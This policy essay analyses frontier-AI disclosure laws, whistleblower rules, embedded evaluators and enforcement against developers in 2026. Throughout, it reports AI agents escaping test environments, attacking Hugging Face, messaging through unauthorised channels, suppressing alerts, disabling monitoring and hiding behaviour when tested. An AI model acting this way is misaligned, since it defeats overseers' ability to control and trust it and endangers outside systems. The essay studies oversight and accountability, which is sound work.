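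As with safety frameworks, publishing some details could help people evade safeguards, and here a model might read them too. News that a company had moved most of its computing to internal research could also push its competitors to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore want companies to publish a general summary and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

Verification is the main weakness. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks if outsiders can't check them. They think it has little reason to, because its reports leave a written record that could later expose it. This argument would be more convincing if many people could read the record, but only a few officials see a confidential report, and they may have nothing to compare it with until something goes wrong.

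The proposal's table of disclosures also covers which behaviours a company monitors and whether staff can report incidents, but not how many incidents there have been. The proposal's text does recommend sharing recent incidents. A summary of OpenAI's risk assessments might have described its test environment as secure until the day the agents escaped, so after July 2026 recent incidents should be among the first things a regulator asks about.

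### Who has whistleblower protection

If a company's report leaves something out, the people most likely to know are its employees. SB 53's special protection covers any "covered employee", which it defines as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This person may report either of two things if they have reasonable cause to believe them:

- the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk;
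- the developer has violated SB 53.

The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The special protection does not cover disclosures to a journalist.

The protection is strong for the people it covers. Suppose a member of a biosecurity team tells the attorney general that the company released a model without a safeguard its framework required, and the company fires them a month later. The employee has to show that the report was probably one factor in the dismissal. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard in a civil case, that it would have fired them anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and make the company pay the employee's legal fees if it loses.

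Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation. The company's directors see the reports at least every quarter, except any director the employee has accused. On a safety team of five, though, a detailed anonymous report may still identify its author.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments to the bill for narrowing who qualifies for protection and weakening safeguards that critics had wanted. The word "illusion" is too strong for employees on risk teams, who gained real rights, but it is fairer for everyone else. For example, an engineer who maintains servers and notices agents exchanging unauthorised messages is probably not "responsible" for the risk of critical safety incidents, as the definition requires. The definition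 also does not mention contractors.

These other employees are still protected by California's general whistleblower law when they report violations of the law, including violations of SB 53. They have less protection than the employees SB 53 covers when a company does something dangerous but legal. At least on the state's reading, OpenAI would not have broken SB 53's reporting rule by keeping the Hugging Face incident secret, so a server engineer who revealed it could not have relied on that rule to show a violation. The narrow definition of an incident therefore also reduces protection for whistleblowers.

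Employees in risk teams can report a danger that breaks no law only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, with the same threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. An employee who sees agents repeatedly escaping from tests has to judge whether this already amounts to a "specific and substantial danger" on that scale. If they misjudge it badly enough, they may lose their protection.

New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, according to the New York State Senate's official list of its contents, so employees there depend on the state's general labour law. This may not disadvantage them much, because that law covers former employees and independent contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no casualty threshold like SB 53's.

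The EU Code treats a policy against retaliation as one sign that a company has a healthy attitude to risk. But when the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter described whistleblower protection as a remaining legal gap. They asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel, with anonymous communication and the same rights that whistleblowers have when they report to national authorities.

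### The incentive not to look

A company can report only what it knows. SB 53's reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, but the law doesn't specify how hard developers have to look. This can make a careless company appear safer than a careful one whose agents misbehave just as often. For example, the careful company might record everything its agents do and find ten attempts to deceive its monitors, while the careless one keeps few records and finds none. The careful company may then have to send ten reports and explain them to its lawyers, its investors and eventually a court.

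Charnock and colleagues note that pressure to publish information about internal governance could discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely, in case they find something they would have to disclose. Nobody has measured this effect in AI companies. It should be weakest when a victim is likely to discover the incident anyway, as Hugging Face could have done, and strongest for deception inside the company, which nobody else can see and which is the only event that SB 53 makes reportable before any harm.

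Confidentiality removes some of the drawbacks of reporting, but legal risk remains. Nothing in SB 53 prevents the attorney general from using an incident report as evidence against the company that sent it. Under the EU Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it can still give investigators the facts they need to prove wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, compares the Code's rule with European data protection law, under which reporting a data breach does not automatically lead to a penalty. The guide adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

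OpenAI disclosed the July 2026 incident and then faced a subpoena and a lawsuit, which could discourage other companies from disclosing incidents. Protecting companies from all consequences of the incidents they report would be worse, because a company could then avoid responsibility for reckless tests by filing a form. A better rule would protect the act of reporting but leave the company liable for its conduct. For example, a court might reduce the penalty for a company that reported promptly and increase it for one that hid the same facts.

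The monitoring duty that OpenAI proposed would address the incentive more directly. If every large developer had to keep certain records of what its agents do and check them for attempted escapes, a company could not avoid discovering such attempts by failing to look for them. The state would then need some way to check that the monitoring worked.

Reports of near misses could also help. The EU Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. For example, a monitor might stop an agent that tries to leave its test environment. Such a report is less embarrassing than a report of an attack because it shows that a safeguard worked. It can be just as useful to other developers, who may be running similar agents with weaker safeguards. When a company's defences stop most attempts, near misses also outnumber serious incidents, so reporting them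 gives developers more chances to learn before an attempt succeeds.

Current rules make little use of near-miss data. Companies that sign the EU Code have to include it in a report only if it seems connected to a serious incident, so the information arrives after the event it might have prevented. SB 53 lets developers voluntarily report incidents involving non-frontier models, but only if the incidents meet its definition of a critical safety incident.

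A wider system would produce many more reports, most of them trivial. Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* lists how to sort incident information among California's important early choices, and argues that the state must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One solution would be to require companies to report near misses immediately if they almost harmed outsiders, and to report the rest as quarterly statistics. Those statistics should include how many tasks the agents performed and what share of them the company monitored, because fifty blocked escapes in a million monitored tasks may be a better safety record than no reported escapes in a million unmonitored ones.

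## How outside evaluators and governments check developers' claims

When a developer tells a regulator that its monitors blocked fifty escape attempts, the regulator usually cannot check the number. Disclosure laws mostly let the developer choose the tests, run them and interpret the results. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU Code of Practice, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework", according to CSIS.

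A developer can report honestly and still give readers the wrong impression. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had greatly sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reported that a private version of the same document, which METR had read, was less definite. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

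The difference matters because Anthropic uses such measurements to decide when it needs stronger precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone reading only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

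### What a proper check requires

An auditor checks whether a company did what it promised, while an evaluator tests the model or its safeguards, though people often use "audit" and "evaluation" interchangeably. For example, a safety framework might require a test of whether a new model can help a novice make a pathogen. An auditor can confirm that staff ran the test before release and reported the right score, but a company can pass that audit even if the test is useless. An evaluator might find that the test was too easy, or that the model could do much better with different instructions.

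Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because some of the most severe loss-of-control risks arise while a company is using a model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and no test of the model alone can reveal those. Apollo points out that tests of a final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

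The proposed solution is an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access to its models, records and staff. The evaluator needs to be independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR has not accepted money from AI companies. It relies mainly on donations and refuses those from employees of frontier developers, but it does use large amounts of free access to the companies' models.

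An evaluator also has to keep secrets, since a leak could help a competitor or an attacker. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This leaves fewer colleagues who can check their work.

Common standards would let outsiders judge the evaluators as well. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for such standards, according to *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. An evaluator with complete access can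 still run a bad test, and if nobody else can repeat it, the mistake may go unnoticed.

Finally, evaluators must be free to publish their findings, or at least to share them with someone outside the company. Otherwise the developer gets useful advice, but the public and the government learn nothing from the evaluation.

### What the laws require

California and New York both considered requiring outside evaluation and then dropped the idea. New York's RAISE Act originally included the requirement, but legislators removed it after fierce opposition. In California, legislators added the requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the bill reached the governor. CSIS takes this history as a sign that such requirements are fragile when industry opposes them. Under both laws, developers must disclose any use of outside evaluators but don't have to use them.

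Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which also places obligations on the auditors. The yearly audits begin in January 2028. Michigan's HB 4668 would also require outside checks, but it was not close to passing when CSIS completed its comparison in June 2026.

OpenAI's June 2026 plan for a federal law, which builds on the three state laws, proposed an annual audit. Khan (2026) analyzes the plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, and points out that the audit would test whether a company had followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions justified.

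In Europe, the AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, but lets them do so internally. The Code of Practice requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to an existing one that is considered safe enough, or the developer can't find adequate experts. AI companies complained that even with these exceptions, the requirement went beyond the Act.

The exception for a shortage of experts is understandable, because requiring outside evaluators doesn't create them. But it is generous while evaluators are so scarce, and it gives a reluctant developer little reason to help train more. A better exception would require the developer to report its search to the AI Office, which could then suggest an evaluator.

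California took up outside evaluation again in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws that Johnson describes. SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the state should require evaluators inside the leading companies.

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would have the state assign embedded evaluators to every developer above the bill's spending threshold, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, so the evaluators could examine a model months before its release. Mowshowitz supports the bill but expects its technical problems to need fixing. He says it carries out recommendations from a November report by the Newsom administration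 and in places goes further.

| Rules | Outside check | Who chooses the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) and RAISE Act (New York) | Optional, but the developer must disclose its use of evaluators | Developer | The developer can decide to have none |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yearly audit from January 2028 | Developer | The developer hires its own auditor |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluation of models with systemic risk | Developer | Exceptions for similar models and a lack of experts |
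| AB 1 (California bill) | Embedded evaluators at large developers | State | The state must find enough qualified people |

AB 1 differs from the other rules mainly in that the state would assign the evaluator. A company that can choose its own evaluator has a reason to prefer an undemanding one, even if both sides act honestly. An evaluator assigned by the state wouldn't depend on the company's goodwill to be invited back. The bill would also let the state's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders, so an evaluator's warning could lead to action.

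Congress might override AB 1 even if California passes it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Khan warns against doing this before the federal government has working evaluation methods, because the state rules would disappear before anything could replace them.

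### The voluntary arrangements of autumn 2026

Developers began admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for a law. In September 2026, Amodei promised ongoing, "employee-like" access to Anthropic for a team such as METR's to verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models. Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on September 12. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

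On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving this access to six METR employees, who work in its offices on company equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can, however, require them to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

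METR began working at Anthropic in August, and the first results appeared on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks holding some fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the company's use of AI. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

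The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said it was removing details that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

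METR's review is an improvement on Anthropic's word alone, because a separate organisation saw the evidence and disagreed with the company on some points. But other researchers can't examine that evidence to check METR's reading of it. METR acknowledges that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so a second team might have reached a different estimate.

OpenAI started more cautiously. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire is a company that studies their internal workings. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI's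 rules for the programme also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of such an agreement. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a selection of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model scores well without doing the task properly). They can also read many transcripts from earlier training and testing. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

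The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. If Transluce found that such a model was deceiving its supervisors, it would have to omit this from its public report. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can raise disputes with it directly. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but is still part of the organisation under review.

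Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer agreement, under which six of the organization's staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. They will study whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research also obtained the right to publicly explain the limits on its work.

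| Arrangement | Scope | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six staff | Anthropic can require redactions; METR can disclose them | METR decides, with no company veto |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can say whether they affected its conclusions | Transluce controls its report, but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
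| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four agreed areas, with limited access | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Apollo Research publishes, and can explain the limits on its work |
| METR and Goodfire at OpenAI | Agreed with OpenAI | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Each publishes its own findings; OpenAI can ask for delays |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised, and Transluce agrees that the access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but also concluded that OpenAI had not met the pledge. OpenAI may still meet it, since it and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. For now, both companies can change the terms or end the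 access whenever they choose.

### Who would do the work

There is no reliable count of qualified evaluators, although California's registry may eventually provide one. Khan wrote in June 2026 that a pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI did not meaningfully exist. METR, one of the leading organisations in the field, lists 27 technical staff on its website, not counting its leaders. If five frontier developers each admitted a team of six, they would need 30 evaluators in total.

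Governments draw on the same small group of outside evaluators as developers do. METR has a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess loss of control. It also partners with Britain's AI Security Institute, which is one of its funders. These arrangements are sensible, but a mistake in METR's methods could affect both a company's assessment and the regulator's understanding of that assessment.

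Money is also a problem, though the sums are small by the industry's standards. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of its main areas of work in 2026. According to Khan, the draft Great American AI Act implies about $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models. Khan thinks computing would be a smaller constraint than salaries and secure facilities, because testing a model takes far less computing than training one. Special hiring rules could help CAISI recruit faster, but it still would not match what developers pay.

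CAISI has voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Khan argues that Congress should consider having the government do the assessments itself, because there are only about five frontier developers. The federal programme for approving cloud services relies on private assessors because it has too many products to examine directly, but frontier AI does not yet have that problem. Developers would not pay government assessors, who could also more easily use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. If the number of models and internal uses grew, a mix of public and private assessors might work better.

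Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* is a guide for officials, who first have to decide which companies to cover, how detailed the companies' frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports. These decisions affect how much anyone can verify, because auditors can do little to check a vague promise.

California also needs the capacity to verify developers' claims. Carnegie says that the state needs a stronger supply of evaluators and a response to recursive self-improvement. METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of the effort the second would require. It took a team about six person-months to produce an estimate for one company, and the estimate had a wide margin of error. A state that wanted such estimates regularly would need a permanent staff. AB 1 provides for a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, and SB 27 would add monthly reports on how developers use their computing power, which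 someone independent would have to verify.

The careers of the people behind the Carnegie report show how hard it is to keep evaluators, regulators and companies apart. One of the writers, Michael Chen, now works for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53's incident reports. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has moved to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised the project and co-wrote the proposal to regulate developers as companies, has moved to OpenAI. Carnegie discloses all this, and it isn't evidence of bias. The state needs people who understand these companies, but many of those people have worked for them or soon will. Khan therefore wants conflict-of-interest rules and cooling-off periods in any programme that hires from the industry.

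### Can auditors be independent of the companies they audit?

An auditor whom the company hires and pays may hesitate to report problems for fear of losing a customer. Khan suggests the usual remedies of rotating auditors and having someone other than the company choose them. METR and Transluce avoid this conflict by working for free, but donors may not want to pay indefinitely for the supervision of some of the world's richest companies. A government could instead charge developers a fee and pay the evaluators itself.

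Evaluators can also depend on developers in non-financial ways. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concluded that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that its authority over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wants it to.

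METR's November reports are some evidence against the charge of deference, since METR publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic, about the early warning threshold. But METR also agreed that the overall risk was low, so the disagreement had little consequence for Anthropic. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR told a developer that its most valuable model was unsafe. The criticism about authority is correct, and METR can't fix the problem by being more careful about conflicts of interest, because only a law can give an evaluator access that the company can't withdraw.

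### Can evaluators keep up with the models?

Evaluations also lag behind the technology. METR published its view of Anthropic's July 15 models almost four months later. By then the company was, by its own estimate, improving its models about twice as fast as before. Khan adds that evaluators have no agreed ways to measure loss of control or progress towards recursive self-improvement, which are among the dangers they most need to assess.

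Embedding evaluators shortens the delay because they can start work while a model is still in training. Some checks also stay useful longer than capability tests. For example, an auditor can use much the same methods next year to check whether a company records what its agents do. But embedded evaluators can't use measurements that no one has invented. Developers will have to help invent them because they have much of the expertise and data, and this gives them influence over what counts as dangerous. In response, Khan proposes publishing the methods, having independent researchers validate them and leaving the final decision to a public body.

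### What if a model behaves differently when tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave well only during that test. Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. If a model hides its worst tendencies during tests, more tests of the same kind will make its developer more confident in a false result.

This is a good argument against relying on tests of a finished model, but also for giving evaluators deeper access. An embedded evaluator can compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary work inside the company, where it has less reason to think it is being tested. Transluce will also be able to read the raw chains of thought of OpenAI's models, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which sometimes show that the model suspects a test. They are useful only if the model writes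 down the reasoning that matters, so Apollo Research is examining whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable.

Other checks don't depend on the model's honesty. An evaluator can try to reach the internet from inside a test environment, or look for channels through which supposedly isolated agents could message each other. OpenAI's agents found such a channel in July, and an outsider would not have needed to know the agents' intentions to look for one beforehand.

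## Enforcement through penalties, consumer law, liability and sector regulators

An evaluator can discover that a developer has broken its promises, but cannot fine the company or order it to stop. In the United States, enforcement falls to attorneys general, consumer protection agencies, private plaintiffs and sector regulators. Most of them had power over AI companies before any state passed a frontier AI law, and in 2026 several began to use it.

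### Fines for breaking a disclosure law

Under SB 53's penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), California can fine a large frontier developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or departing from its own safety framework. The fine depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. Only the attorney general can sue for it, according to AGORA. The clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, so a start-up that released a frontier model without the required report would face no fine under it.

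Legislators had considered much larger fines. An earlier version of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, based penalties on the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The limits were 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model trained with $300 million of computing power, the limits would have been $30 million and $90 million.

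In the simplest economic model of deterrence, a company that cares only about money obeys a rule if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the gain from breaking it. Suppose a framework requires a test that would delay a release by two weeks, and skipping the test is worth 0.5% of the company's annual revenue. The government has a 25% chance of detecting and proving the violation, and it always imposes the maximum fine. The maximum under the EU AI Act is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table uses 3% for both companies, and the smaller one earns just over $500 million because SB 53's fines apply only to developers with revenue above that amount.

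| | $500 million revenue | $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from skipping the test | $2.5 million | $100 million |
| Maximum fine, SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected fine, SB 53 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Chance of detection needed to deter, SB 53 | More than 100% | More than 100% |
| Maximum fine, EU | $15 million | $600 million |
| Expected fine, EU | $3.75 million | $150 million |
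| Chance of detection needed to deter, EU | 17% | 17% |

Both companies would profit from breaking California's rule even if the state were certain to catch them. The European fine grows with a company's size, so it deters both once the chance of detection passes one in six. California could add together the fines for several violations, but the larger company would have to commit 400 before its expected fines matched its gain. The penalty clause leaves unclear whether each day of non-compliance counts as a separate violation.

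The result depends on the assumed gain. If skipping the test saved the smaller company only $200,000, California's expected fine would be enough to deter it. That fine would hardly matter to the larger company, which takes in about $55 million a day. The European figures are also ceilings, and regulators may impose far less. The European Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the market may worry a developer more than any fine.

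### Consumer protection and public nuisance

California's older Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, can cost a company far more than SB 53. A practice can be fraudulent under the law if it is likely to deceive the public, and when the state sues, it doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

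Attorney General Rob Bonta used this law to sue OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His department had announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on September 29, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two main arguments. The first is that OpenAI deceived the public by giving assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while ignoring its own policies and signs that agents had escaped. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance because it threatens any computer connected to the internet. Public nuisance claims target conditions that endanger a whole community, such as pollution.

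Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI told Boone that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It also said it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

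The title of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. California had already concluded that the break-in was below SB 53's reporting threshold, so it sued under general law instead. The case is the best example from 2026 for the view that ordinary law is flexible enough for frontier AI. It also suggests that ordinary law can be slow, since the state sued almost four months after the attack and could spend years in court.

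The investigation also led OpenAI to tell the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a number that no disclosure law had required it to publish. But the state accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

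Nuisance is the more ambitious claim, but it lets a judge order a company to end a continuing danger before anyone is hurt. In 2017 a California appeals court held three manufacturers liable for nuisance because they had promoted lead paint that they knew was hazardous, and they later settled for $305 million. Old paint remains a danger while it is on the wall, whereas OpenAI can argue that it has already repaired its test environment. The judge would also have to decide how a company should contain an AI agent, with no detailed statute as a guide.

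The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices nationwide. It is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for possible violations of the FTC Act, according to *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on September 30 that the inquiry began before the OpenAI incident and extends to METR. By October 15 the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (Washenko, 2026). An investigation is not an accusation, and when the FTC confirmed this one, it had not said which conduct it was examining.

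Under the FTC Act, a practice can be unfair if it is "likely to cause" substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits don't outweigh that injury. The FTC can therefore act before anyone is injured. But it usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the Act's general ban on unfair practices. It has to obtain an order against the company and then show that the company violated it.

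On November 12, four nonprofits asked the same San Francisco court to go much further and stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They also rely on the Unfair Competition Law. The practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). As of November 13, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

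Unlike the attorney general, a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice. The nonprofits may meet this requirement, because the California Supreme Court decided in 2023 that staff time a medical association had spent responding to an insurer's policy could count as such a loss. The remedy is a larger difficulty, because California courts can refuse an injunction that would require them to settle complex questions of economic policy, and the legislature had already chosen disclosure over a ban in SB 53. The suit is therefore a poor substitute for a law on when development should stop, even if some of the plaintiffs' factual claims are right.

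### How safety claims become evidence

Both sets of plaintiffs use the companies' own statements as evidence against them. In a deception case, the published claim may itself be the violation. If a company writes that it tests models in isolation but knows that they can reach the internet, the state can compare the web page with the company's internal records. A vague word such as "robust" makes deception harder to prove, because the company can call it an opinion.

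A company's publications can also be used to prove what it knew. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta also cited OpenAI research published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The state can use both to argue that another escape is foreseeable. A plaintiff in a negligence case can use a company's safety framework in a similar way, since a company that has called a precaution necessary will struggle to convince a jury that the precaution was excessive.

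The nonprofits use much more general warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly", and a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. These quotations are weak evidence about any particular practice, and Altman wrote his post several months before OpenAI existed, though they may still impress a judge.

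Lawyers who read these complaints may advise developers to publish less about danger. Silence is also legally risky, because customers can sue over a failure to warn and public companies must tell investors about material risks. There is no such legal pressure to publish a voluntary research paper on a weakness in a developer's monitoring, so lawyers would probably cut that first. Disclosure laws can prevent some of this by requiring publication. Consumer protection lawyers can then check the published statements against the facts.

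### Negligence and product liability

People harmed by an AI system can sue for damages. In a negligence case, they must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused their injury. Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the probability and size of the harm it would prevent. If $2 million of monitoring would have removed a 1% chance of a $1 billion accident, it would have prevented an average of $10 million in harm, and a company that skipped it was careless by that test. Product liability covers defective designs and inadequate warnings, and in many states the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness.

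Florida used nearly all of these theories when it sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. The complaint has four counts of deceptive and unfair practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, and one each of fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (Washington Examiner, *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*). The alleged harms include suicides, help for mass shooters and addiction among minors. Florida seeks damages and up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). It also wants the court to stop OpenAI from collecting minors' data without notice (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

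Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* covers a private suit with similar claims. A woman alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her stalker's delusions and helped him plan violence. She had reported the abuse to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, did not restrict his account. If she can prove this, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

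Liability works best in cases like hers, with an identifiable victim and a product that the company offered to the public. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were experimental and nobody had bought them, so product liability would probably not apply, though negligence still could. AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, would bar OpenAI from defending itself by saying that the agents had acted on their own.

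### Why liability weakens for catastrophes

A company cannot pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets could spend $10 million on a precaution that would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $500 billion disaster. The precaution would prevent $500 million of harm on average, fifty times its cost. But the developer's own expected loss is only $5 million, because it can lose no more than its assets. If it cares only about money, it will not buy the precaution. This problem is much less severe for Google, which has far more to lose than a start-up.

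Causation would also be hard to prove. After a biological attack, investigators would have to find out which model the attacker used, whether the model gave the attacker any help beyond what textbooks offer, and whether a better safeguard would have stopped the attack. An attacker who ran an open-weight model on a private computer might leave no records. A developer could argue that the attacker alone was responsible. Its safety framework may weaken this argument, because a company that tests whether its models can help someone make a pathogen has foreseen that somebody might try.

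Some victims could recover nothing, however strong their evidence. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held that businesses near a large gas leak could not sue in negligence for financial losses that did not result from injury to people or property. A cyberattack that closed banks for a week could cause billions of dollars in such losses.

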